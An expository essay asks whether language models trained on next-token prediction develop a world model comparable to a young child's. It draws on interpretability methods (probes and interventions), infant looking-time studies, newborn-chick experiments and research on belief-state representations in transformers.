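# Does predicting text build a world model like the one a child builds?

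## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns from written text by predicting what comes next. A young child learns by looking, touching, moving about and listening to people, and develops a working picture of where everyday things are, what they are like and what happens to them. Researchers in AI, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether a language model develops anything comparable. According to Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, language technology researchers split almost evenly in a 2022 survey on whether some models trained only on text could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

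A language model is trained only on written descriptions of events such as a glass being pushed off a table. Its data include many more falls than a toddler will see in her life. In one the glass shatters on kitchen tiles, in another it lands on carpet and rolls under the sofa, and elsewhere somebody asks how to get splinters out of a rug. The toddler may encounter only one glass, but she feels its weight, pushes it, watches it go over the edge, hears the crash and sees her father's face. The next day she tries a plastic cup, which bounces. She experiences all this directly, though she could describe almost none of it.

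### Predicting the next token

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the long first stage before any training for conversation or tasks, the network receives a stretch of existing text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text runs "The glass slid off the table and" and the next token is "shattered". A network that gave "shattered" a probability of 0.4 has a loss of about 0.9, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The training program then shifts the network's weights (the stored numbers that determine how it computes) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to more text.

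The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. After that opening some authors write "shattered", others write "bounced", and one brings in the cat. If P is the true spread of continuations and Q is the network's set of probabilities, the average loss is

$$H(P) + D_{KL}(P \parallel Q)$$

H(P), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text, and no network can get below it. The other term measures how far Q lies from P and reaches zero only when the two match. Nobody knows P for ordinary English, but researchers who generate their own training data know P for that data, which is one attraction of artificial data. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small networks on transcripts of several variants of the board game Othello. Because they knew P, they could score each network on a scale where 0 is no better than a uniform guess and 1 is the entropy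 limit. All the networks scored above 0.98.

Nothing in the formula refers to glasses, and a network can lower its loss in any way that works. One way is to count. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The best pet is a", where a model could tally how often "dog" or "cat" follows. Another way is to build an internal structure that keeps track of the glass and predict from that. Either would lower the loss, so we can learn little from the training objective about which one a given network uses.

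### Reading a network's activity, and changing it

Good answers do not settle the matter either. A model may answer a question about a falling glass correctly because the same question and answer were in its training text, or because some surface cue reveals the answer. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, therefore consider two kinds of evidence as well as behaviour: what information a network's activity encodes, and whether the network uses that information.

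A language model processes text in layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token so far and uses these lists to compute the next layer's. The lists are the network's internal activity. The networks of Chawla and colleagues have eight layers, with 512 numbers per token in each. The weights are fixed after training, so only the activity changes from one sentence to the next. If a network keeps any record that the glass now lies on the floor, that record has to be in the activity.

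To check whether a language model represents where a glass is, a researcher can write a few thousand short stories about glasses, record the model's activity at the last word of each, and label each story "table" or "floor". She then trains a simple decoder, called a probe, to predict the label from the activity, and tests it on new stories. The probe is usually a weighted sum of the activity values. High accuracy shows that the activity contains the glass's location in a form that a simple decoder can read.

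A flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, so its success does not show that the network worked the information out. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving every word a random label and checking whether the probe can learn those labels too. If it can, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network. Probes with a hidden layer did badly on this check and linear probes did fairly well, which is one reason researchers mostly use linear probes.

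A probe may also succeed because the answer can be read directly from the input. If half of the stories end with the word "floor", a decoder that sees only the words will score well. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, therefore count a structure as learned only if no equally simple function could read it from the input. They note that this test is demanding, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough picture of things like geography. A probe's score should thus be compared with the score that simple features of the input reach without the network's computation. A probe's failure is hard to interpret as well. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions that have leaked into training data, gives the standard reading that a failed linear probe shows only that a linear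 decoder could not find the property at that place in the network.

Finally, the network may not use what the probe finds. Its later layers could ignore the part of the activity that holds the record. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies that tested for this. Some found that the network relied on the features a probe had found, while others found that it did not always do so.

The remedy is to change the activity and watch the output, which is an intervention. A clear early case, from 2017, is a network that Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Li and colleagues use it as their worked example. One single unit in the network tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers held that unit at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. In larger models researchers more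 often add a whole direction to the activity:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the activity at some layer, v is often the difference between the average activity in two sets of texts (glass on the table, glass on the floor), and α sets the strength. If the story then continues as though the glass were on the floor, that is evidence that the direction v influences what the network writes.

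Interventions have weaknesses too. Beckmann and Queloz describe a well-known case in which researchers raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, but the network never reaches that level by itself, so the case is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary levels. Activity can also leave its natural range without such extreme doses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this often happens across a wide variety of intervention methods. An intervention can also produce the expected output through a pathway that is normally inactive, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) records a dispute over how common this is in practice. It seems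 right to conclude, as Barez, Wu and colleagues do in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that a successful intervention is evidence of causal influence but does not by itself explain the mechanism.

### The two parts of a world model

The idea that a mind contains a model of its surroundings goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. The organism can use this model to try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. For example, a person can judge whether a bridge will bear a train without building bridges and sending trains over them.

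For Craik, a model must have a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, but it need not look like it. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like a tide, but it added up oscillations of different frequencies so that the result rose and fell as the water does at a given place. Craik divided the use of a model into three steps: translating outside events into symbols, deriving other symbols from these, and translating the result back into events. When the toddler sees a glass at the table's edge, the sight becomes a pattern of neural activity, this leads to another pattern that stands for a broken glass, and she reaches out to catch the glass.

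A world model involves two abilities, which later research often studies separately. The first is representing how things are now, for example that the glass is at the edge. This is called a state representation. The second is predicting how things will change, for example that the glass will fall if somebody pushes it. This is called a forward model, and it usually takes a state and an action and gives the next state. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats the forward model as the core of a world model, as does the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward.

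People who study the insides of language models mostly mean the state representation. Chawla and colleagues state this outright, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. The latter give an exact definition, with a robot vacuum cleaner as the example. Let w be the real living room, α the camera that turns it into input, f the layers that turn the input into activity, and g a simple decoder. Let φ be a simple description of the room itself, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The activity contains a world model if

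$$\varphi(w) = g(f(\alpha(w)))$$

or nearly so. In words, decoding the activity gives the same answer as describing the room directly. The definition concerns the inside of the network and not its accuracy. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored list of move sequences, and there would be little point in saying that it had a model of the game.

Forward models also vary in sophistication. Mitchell describes a ranking by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas that uses models of the solar system. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be relative to one another later. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The equivalent for the glass would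 be to predict correctly what happens if it is full, or if the floor is a trampoline.

Many disputes arise because people use "world model" to mean either a representation of the world's current state or the ability to compute what an action would do. Suppose a probe can read from a network's activity, with accuracy well above the baseline, whether a glass is on the table or on the ground. One researcher reports a world model. Another replies that the network has none, because nothing in the experiment shows that it can compute what a push would do. The two may agree on all the facts. Li and colleagues describe heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Even people who both mean the state representation can mean different things by it. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense, in which the state of the world is merely decodable, from a strong one,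 in which the model must also be coherent, affect the output and support generalisation to new situations.

### Four meanings of "comparable"

The other loose word in the question is "comparable", which can mean at least four things.

A world model "like" a child's can mean one with the same content. Such a model would represent that objects go on existing behind a screen, that unsupported things fall, and that a cup holds water only when it is upright. Psychologists call such everyday expectations about objects intuitive physics, and look for them in infants.

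A world model like a child's can mean one that is as reliable in new situations. A four-year-old who has never seen a glass on a tilting tray aboard a boat will still expect it to fall, whereas a system that has only stored common cases may fail on an unusual one. Comparing children and models fairly is difficult. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a child may fail a test because she misunderstood the wording, and a model because it could not produce the required answer format. Human participants also often get instructions and practice trials that models don't. The researchers warn against reading human tendencies into a model too easily, and against dismissing an ability because the model reaches it in an unfamiliar way.

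Having a world model can mean having a connection to things and not only to words, which philosophers call grounding. For a toddler, "glass" is linked to a cold, smooth object that she can reach for, while for a text-only model it is linked to words like "window", "drink" and "shatter". Critics of text-only learning hold that links between words alone never amount to meaning.

The question can also be whether the model learns by a similar route. A child learns through sensorimotor experience, which comes from her senses and from moving her own body. Routes can be compared by measuring things such as the order in which abilities appear. Language models acquire words roughly in order of frequency, as Barez and colleagues report, while a child's order also depends on how concrete and how long the words are. The route may not matter to an engineer, but it matters a great deal to a psychologist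 who hopes to use language models as a theory of how children learn.

Two learners can give the same answers even if they learned in different ways and would not cope equally well with a change. For example, someone who has memorised a street map and someone who has walked the city for years may give the same directions, but one may do better than the other when a street is closed.

### Which models can answer the question

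Testing the leading models of 2026 is not enough to show what text prediction achieves, because they have learned from more than text. Their developers also train them on images, and by trial and error on tasks, with a reward for success. If such a model says correctly where the glass will land, the answer alone doesn't show whether it learned this from text, pictures or practice. This confound is partly deliberate. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form given enough video, 3D simulation and other data beyond text, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. The confound is also easy to miss because "large language model" now often covers systems that process images. Such a system may also act. When an agent deletes a file and then cannot open it, it gets feedback on the word "delete" that it could not get from passively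 reading text.

In 2023, Kim and Schuster gave models short texts about objects in boxes and asked what each box held after several moves. As *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) recounts, pure-text models with up to 175 billion parameters failed entirely. The ability first appeared in GPT-3.5, a closed model specialised for computer code. Its training recipe was undisclosed, so outsiders could not tell whether the code or something else had made the difference. The 2026 paper tested small language models to see what pretraining on ordinary language yields by itself, and found the ability in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

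Small models trained under controlled conditions give the cleanest test of whether prediction builds a world model. The best known is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on the moves of Othello games. Researchers know all of its training data and the true state of the board at every move, so they can compare the network's activity with the board. They can also intervene on that activity freely. This requires access to the weights, which is one reason most such work uses small models and narrow tasks. However, an Othello board has only 64 squares and fixed rules, so it is much simpler than the world that English describes. A positive result shows that prediction can build a representation of the board's state, but not whether it does the same for everyday things like kitchens and glasses.

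Text-only models trained on ordinary writing are closer to the question, but their results are harder to interpret. Nobody knows exactly what their training text contains, and they tend to be smaller or older than the leading systems, so a failure may reflect their size rather than the limits of text. The leading multimodal models also learn from pictures and practice, so their successes don't show what text alone can do. But if one of them fails even with that help, the failure is some evidence against text alone as well.

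## What infants know about the world and how they learn it

Psychologists who study infants, like researchers who study neural networks, want to know what a learner represents internally, but the learner cannot tell them. A four-month-old can't answer questions or follow instructions, and she has only just begun to reach for things. So much of what psychologists believe about the first year of life rests on how long infants look at different things.

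According to the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (1994), a creature knows something about its surroundings when it systematically uses that knowledge to infer things it cannot perceive. A baby who expects a ball to be behind the cushion where it has just vanished meets this demanding standard, because her state representation goes beyond what she sees. A baby who only follows a rolling ball with her eyes does not meet it.

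### Testing infants with impossible events

Infants younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth that somebody has placed over a toy, although they can grasp both cloths and toys. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants this young do not represent hidden objects, so for them the toy stops existing when it disappears. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, pointed out another explanation. Infants of that age generally cannot perform one action to make another possible, so they may know where the toy is and still fail to get it.

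The violation-of-expectation method tests infants without requiring them to act. An experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant looks at it much less than at first, a process called habituation. The infant then sees two test events, one possible and one physically impossible. If she looks longer at the impossible one, the researchers infer that she expected something else.

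The best-known example uses a screen that swings back and forth like a drawbridge. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) introduced it, and Baillargeon then used it with infants of about four and a half months. The infants first watched the screen swing through a half circle, from lying flat towards them to flat away from them. An experimenter then stood a box behind the screen, so that the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen stopped where it would have touched the box. In the impossible event, it kept going through the space where the box had stood, then swung back to reveal the box intact. A second experimenter had lowered the box through the floor and raised it again. The twelve infants who saw these events looked at the impossible one for an average of 29.2 seconds and the possible one for 17.7.

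To test whether infants just enjoy a bigger swing, Baillargeon showed twelve others the same two movements with no box, and they looked about equally long at both (15.1 and 16.2 seconds). The infants who saw the box had also just grown tired of the full swing, so if they had only wanted something new, they should have looked longer at the possible event.

To be surprised here, an infant has to represent a box she cannot see and expect the screen to stop when it meets the box. This requires a state representation and at least a simple forward model, though the experiment tests the two only in combination.

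The result was weaker in younger infants. Among 40 infants of about three and a half to four months, Baillargeon found no overall difference, but those who had habituated quickly did look longer at the impossible event. Splitting a group after seeing the data can easily produce false patterns, so Baillargeon repeated the experiment with 24 new infants and a Mr Potato Head in place of the box. Again, only the fast habituators looked longer at the impossible event (22.0 seconds against 14.2).

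Spelke's experiments tested further principles. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) describes one in which four-month-olds watched an experimenter hold a ball above a gap in a raised surface and drop it behind a screen. The screen was then removed to show the ball on the floor below. In the test, the infants saw the same thing with a ball that fitted through the gap and with one that was too wide for it. They looked longer when the wide ball appeared on the floor.

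Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992), in *Origins of knowledge*, concluded from a series of such experiments that young infants' reasoning respects continuity (objects move along connected paths) and solidity (objects do not pass through each other), but not gravity or inertia. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, found a similar split: six-month-olds expected a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path, but did not appear to expect the path to be smooth. So a four-month-old may expect a glass hidden behind a milk jug to still exist, but not expect it to fall when pushed off the table.

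### How far to trust looking times

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, challenged the drawbridge result. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at a block, or an impossible event in which the swing seemed to pass through the block. All the infants then saw all three events and a fourth, a shorter swing with no block. The researchers concluded that the infants looked longer or shorter because of their preferences for the new and the familiar. Infants who are not yet tired of an event often prefer to see more of it, and the impossible event contains the swing they already know.

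Other measures give mixed support. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, showed six-month-olds either an openly new object or one secretly swapped in for another. Looking time rose equally in both cases, but the infants looked towards other people more after the secret swap. Pupil widening, a sign of surprise, gives weaker support. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* found the expected response to hidden objects at 18 months and no sign of it at 10.

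*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that looking times measure more than novelty. The paper combines 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. For each study, it reports how much longer infants looked at a new but expected event than at a familiar one, and how much longer they looked at an unexpected event than at the expected one. The two effects were similar in size (0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations). If both were responses to visual novelty, the same factors should predict both, but they did not. Infants who habituated faster responded more strongly only to novelty, and younger infants responded more strongly only to unexpected events.

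One of two tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results. The harsher of two corrections for this bias reduced the violation effect to 0.17, still above zero. All the published papers in the analysis date from 2005 or later, and most are about people and other agents. The analysis therefore supports the method more than it supports the classic experiments on hidden objects.

Large replications have also had mixed results. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first decade of ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once. Infants' preference for baby talk held up across 67 laboratories, but their reported preference for helpful characters over unhelpful ones did not replicate (*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 2025). None of the projects in the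 review retested the hidden-object experiments. McMillan and colleagues also note that testing more babies does not reveal whether a long look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, found that two-year-olds failed to show knowledge of solidity and support when they had to predict how an event would turn out, even though four-month-olds seem to succeed on looking tasks. One possible explanation is that a looking task only requires an infant to notice that a finished event looks wrong, whereas a search task requires a child to work out the result in advance and act on it. If so, children have this knowledge early but find it hard to use.

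### What the child's model contains by age two to four

By her third or fourth year, a child's model of the world covers far more than boxes and screens. She knows that the teddy she left in the car is still there. This kind of knowledge takes time to develop. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes a 1996 experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey in which a toy duck and a child's shoe appeared in turn from opposite sides of one screen. When the screen was removed, 10-month-olds were no more surprised to see one object than two, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. They tracked the objects by where they went and paid little attention to what they were.

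The child's model also includes places. Barbara Landau and colleagues led a young blind child from her mother to each of three objects in a room, returning to the mother each time. The child could then walk roughly the right way from one object straight to another, a path she had never taken. She must have stored something like distances and directions. Sighted toddlers have such a map too, but use it in a limited way. When 18-month-olds lost their bearings in a rectangular room, they used its shape to search for a hidden toy and ignored a brightly coloured wall that could have shown them which corner was right.

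Infants form expectations about people early, and these expectations involve causes. In one experiment that Spelke reports, three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier and touch an object, which lit up. With the barrier gone, they looked longer if the hand still took the detour. The effect disappeared if the object had lit up without being touched, so the infants' expectations of the hand depended on whether it had made something happen. By ten months, infants who have seen someone work harder to reach one target than another expect that person to choose the first when both are equally easy to reach.

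Finally, the child represents her own body and where she is looking from. At three months, babies lean forward as a window approaches, to see more of what is behind it, and pull their heads back from an approaching surface of the same size. Four-month-olds who were moved in a chair while watching a partly hidden rod could tell whether the rod itself was moving. Children take longer to understand other people's viewpoints. In the early 1980s John Flavell and colleagues laid a picture of a turtle flat on a table between a child and an adult. Three-year-olds could say whether the adult saw the turtle, but many did not grasp that a turtle the right way up for them was upside down for the adult. Most children master this at about four or five.

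### Do infants start with knowledge or learn it?

Spelke thinks that infants start with at least six systems of core knowledge, which cover objects, places, number, geometry, agents and social beings. She thinks these systems work from birth, automatically and unconsciously, and that humans share them with many other animals. They are also abstract, so the system for objects treats a grape and a car alike, as solid things that move continuously. Spelke favours a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that this system resembles the physics engine in a video game. That would make it a forward model, since a physics engine takes the positions and motions of objects and computes where they will be a moment later.

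Newborn chicks provide the best evidence for this side. Nobody can raise human babies in an artificial world, but chicks can walk on their first day, need no parents, and become attached to the first object they see. Wood, Ullman and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised eight of them in chambers whose walls showed one virtual object in an otherwise empty room (*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, 2024). Nothing ever passed out of sight behind anything else. After four days, two screens rose and the object moved behind one of them. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object. In harder trials, a screen slid over the object and carried it away, and seven of the eight still chose correctly.

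Wood and colleagues then raised four chicks in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. After thousands of these events, the chicks still waited at the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. The second experiment does not rule out that the chicks simply ran to where they had last seen the object. The harder trials make that explanation less plausible, because the object was last visible in the middle of the room.

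Chicks also seem to know something about size and solidity. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) let chicks choose between two screens, only one of which was slanted, tall or wide enough to hide an object. The chicks chose that one, even when they had never touched the object.

The opposing view is that infants learn these things from experience, using general methods of learning. Baillargeon left this possibility open in 1987, suggesting that infants might be born with a mechanism that learns from only a few observations. They could make such observations even before they can reach properly, when they wave their arms and see their hands pass in front of and behind things. The evidence for learning includes infants' late grasp of gravity and inertia, the findings with the duck and the shoe, and the weak results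 at three and a half months. Experience matters for chicks too. According to Wood and colleagues, chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence. But they may not need much experience. Chicks raised with a single object learn to recognise it from new angles, as *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) recounts, whereas machine-learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images.

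The chick studies are strong evidence that some animals don't need to watch things go behind other things to acquire object permanence. It is less clear how much this applies to humans. Newborn babies can see a partly hidden rod as one object, but only if it moves in rapid jumps, and we can't tell from looking times at three or four months whether infants were born with their knowledge or learned it quickly. Inborn knowledge may also be partly learned. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of activity cross its retina, and Wood and colleagues suggest that these compact, smoothly moving patterns train the brain to expect objects. If they are right, the chick has its knowledge at hatching but learned part of it beforehand, from activity that its own nervous system produced.

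### Learning by prediction

Infants do learn from regularities in what they hear. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport asked how a baby finds words in speech, which has no reliable pauses between them. They played eight-month-olds two minutes of a synthetic voice that ran four made-up words together in random order, as in "bidakupadotigolabubidaku". The only clue to where a word ended was the probability of one syllable following another:

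$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{current}) = \frac{\text{number of times the pair occurs}}{\text{number of times the current syllable occurs}}$$

Inside a word, the probability of the next syllable given the current one was 1. For example, "da" always followed "bi". At the end of a word it was about one in three, because any of the other three words could come next. Afterwards the infants listened longer to sequences that crossed a word boundary (7.6 seconds) than to the words themselves (6.8 seconds), so they could tell the two apart.

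The simplest language models do something similar when they count which token follows which. However, the experiment does not show that the infants were predicting, because they could have stored chunks of sound they heard often and found the others less familiar. It also does not show that they knew anything about the world, since the words had no meaning.

Some psychologists thought that infants went beyond such statistics. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds who had heard patterns like "ga ti ti" noticed when new syllables broke the pattern, and argued that some neural networks could not learn such a rule. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea again in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no effect in data from 650 infants. This result removes one of the better-known reasons for thinking that infants learn language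 differently from networks, although it does not show that they learn in the same way.

Many neuroscientists think prediction matters more widely in the brain. In an influential 1999 model by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard, each stage of the visual system predicts the activity of the stage below, and only the errors travel upwards. The best-established case is reward, where dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. Spelke notes that infants' brains also react to surprising changes in phrases. But a brain can register surprise without learning mainly from prediction errors, and whether the cortex learns mainly from them remains unsettled.

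For the chicks from the unnatural world, the object always reappeared behind the other screen, so a learner that only reduced its prediction errors should have come to expect this. Either the chicks never learned the pattern or they learned it and ignored it when searching. In both cases, something besides prediction shaped what they did.

### What any comparison must match

A fair comparison between a language model and a child needs to take account of the following:

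- The child's model covers things that are out of sight, so a system that keeps track only of what its input currently mentions falls short of it.
- It works on unfamiliar events. Few babies have seen a drawbridge close on a clown-faced box.
- It links objects with places, agents, causes and the child's own viewpoint. Success with objects alone would match only a part of it.
- Noticing that an outcome is impossible is easier than predicting the outcome and acting on it. Two-year-olds can fail the harder test, so researchers should give the model and the child the same kind.
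- Infants know much of this before they can reach well, crawl or speak. Fast habituators pass the drawbridge test at three and a half months, mature reaching begins at about four, and infants do not confidently understand common words until about fourteen. Skilled action and language therefore cannot be the source of the earliest knowledge, though looking, listening and development before birth all could be.

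## The case that predicting text requires modelling the world

Unlike an infant, who can watch a ball roll behind a cushion, a text-only model has only sentences about balls and cushions. But some AI researchers think that a network has to model what those sentences describe in order to predict them well. People write about a world, so its state helps determine which words come next.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that a network cannot become good at predicting the next token unless it grasps "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He accepted that the network learns statistics, but argued that it can only compress them by capturing what produces them in the world. Since people's thoughts and feelings shape what they write, he expected a good enough predictor to work those out too. Geoffrey Hinton,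 who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued much the same.

### A lamp and a switch

An imaginary collection of short texts about a lamp makes the argument exact. The lamp is off at the start of each text. At each of ten steps, the writer tosses a coin to choose between "Ann pushes the switch" and "Ann waits". The text then ends with "The lamp is on" or "The lamp is off". Each push changes the lamp's state, so the lamp is on at the end if the number of pushes is odd.

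Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the loss on the final word in bits. A predictor that ignores the pushes can at best give "on" and "off" a probability of one half each, so its loss is $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$ bit per report. A predictor that tracks whether the number of pushes is odd or even can give the right word a probability of 1, so its loss is zero.

A predictor can track the lamp by storing a single digit that flips with every push. The digit is a state representation and the flipping rule is a simple forward model, so this predictor has both parts of a world model, though only for one lamp. Partial tracking doesn't reduce the loss. If a predictor misses one of ten steps, that step has a 50% chance of being a push, so the loss is still a full bit. Memorising every sequence would work for ten steps, which have 1,024 possible sequences, but thirty steps have more than a billion.

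The example also shows that training creates no pressure to represent facts that don't affect the text. Suppose the lamp is red, but none of the texts mentions its colour or anything that depends on it. The loss depends only on the probabilities given to words, so a network that represented the colour would score the same as one that did not. If one text in a thousand named the colour, there would be slight pressure to represent it. The same goes for the warmth of the bulb or the feel of the switch. People do write about colour and warmth, so what a text-only model could learn about the world depends on how much of it affects what people write.

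The loss also does not reward truth. Suppose half of the texts come from a narrator who always reports the opposite of the lamp's state, and the opening line of each text reveals who is writing. The best predictor then has to track both the narrator and the lamp, and predict "off" in this narrator's texts when the lamp is on.

### Modelling the writer

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) described a writer as someone who has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces words. Only the words reach the network, but if it can infer the writer's beliefs from the start of a document, it will predict the rest better. For example, to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", it helps to know what else somebody with this belief is likely to think. Andreas claimed that language models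 sometimes infer approximate and partial versions of such beliefs and intentions, which then influence the models' output.

To test this, Andreas generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, using three types of simulated author. One type believed one set of propositions, another believed a second set, and the third believed both sets, including propositions that contradicted each other. Andreas then trained a small network to predict the text, without labelling the documents by author type. A linear probe of the network's activity at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98 per cent of new documents. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for the first type, 89 per cent of the time it produced only propositions that this type believed.

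Real writers are harder to infer. In an example from Andreas, the narrator of a story never ate grilled cheese before her mother died. A 2022 version of GPT-3 continued the story by saying that her mother always made it for her when she was a child, a contradiction no coherent author would have written.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In the lamp texts, a careful reader always knows the lamp's state. Usually, though, the clues are incomplete, and a reader can only guess at the state with more or less confidence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what a good predictor must track in that case, and whether trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) track it.

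They generated text with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One simple example repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins midway gives each of the three positions probability 1/3. If the first digit she sees is a 1, the fixed 1 is twice as likely to have produced it as the random position, which gives 1 only half the time. So she thinks the random position comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If she then sees another 1, only the random position can have produced it, so she knows that a 0 follows.

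Her probabilities for the hidden states make up her belief state, η. Let $T^{(x)}$ be a table that gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of moving from one to the other while emitting token x. After seeing x, her new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, only makes the new probabilities add up to one. For the lamp, the update is just the flip.

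Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield showed in 2001 that an optimal predictor must distinguish all pasts that lead to different probabilities for the whole future, even if those pasts give the same odds for the next token. In the example, someone who has seen nothing and someone who has seen 1 and then 0 both give the next digit even odds, but their beliefs differ, and so will their later predictions. A network trained to predict only one token ahead can therefore benefit from keeping more information than that token requires. Strictly, the result applies only to networks that carry a single state forward through the text. For transformers, which can look back at every earlier token, this conclusion is only a hypothesis.

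The hypothesis held up in small transformers. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer could reach formed a fractal. Shai and colleagues used 20 per cent of the data to fit a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer to the ideal beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

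Another process resembled the lamp. It emits two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. The researchers measured the distances between different beliefs as represented in the network's activity. These closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for later predictions, although no single layer held them all.

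These worlds had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the researchers did not change the network's activity to see whether it used the beliefs. A network can also predict well without this layout. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the second process perfectly, but its beliefs did not have the linear form.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the behaviour of two simple automata that respond to each other, a setting closer to the one Andreas had in mind. The networks represented beliefs about each automaton in a separate part of their activity, and linear probes recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers then added the missing intervention. They replaced the belief about one automaton with a belief from another sequence, and the network's predictions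 moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implied. The automata are far simpler than two people in a conversation, but the result shows that next-token training can produce separate, working models of interacting agents.

### Does training find the model?

The formal argument concerns the best possible predictor. Real networks fall short of it, and a simpler method may achieve most of the same reduction in loss. Suppose we change the lamp texts so that nine in ten contain either no push or one push, equally often, and the rest contain several, with odd and even numbers equally common. A network could then predict "off" after no push and "on" after one push, and give even odds otherwise. Its average loss would be 0.1 bits, against 1 bit for a network that ignores the pushes. It would achieve 90 per cent of the possible reduction in loss without tracking the lamp through a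 series of pushes.

Real language models show signs of both. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, and when the researchers wrote a different belief into the models' activity, the predictions shifted to match it. Yet Qwen3.5-9B, the model they examined most closely, typically predicted only as accurately as a predictor that looks at the last three to five tokens. They suggest that the activity contains information that the output does not fully reflect. They had also chosen processes that the models could predict well, so the models may do worse on others.

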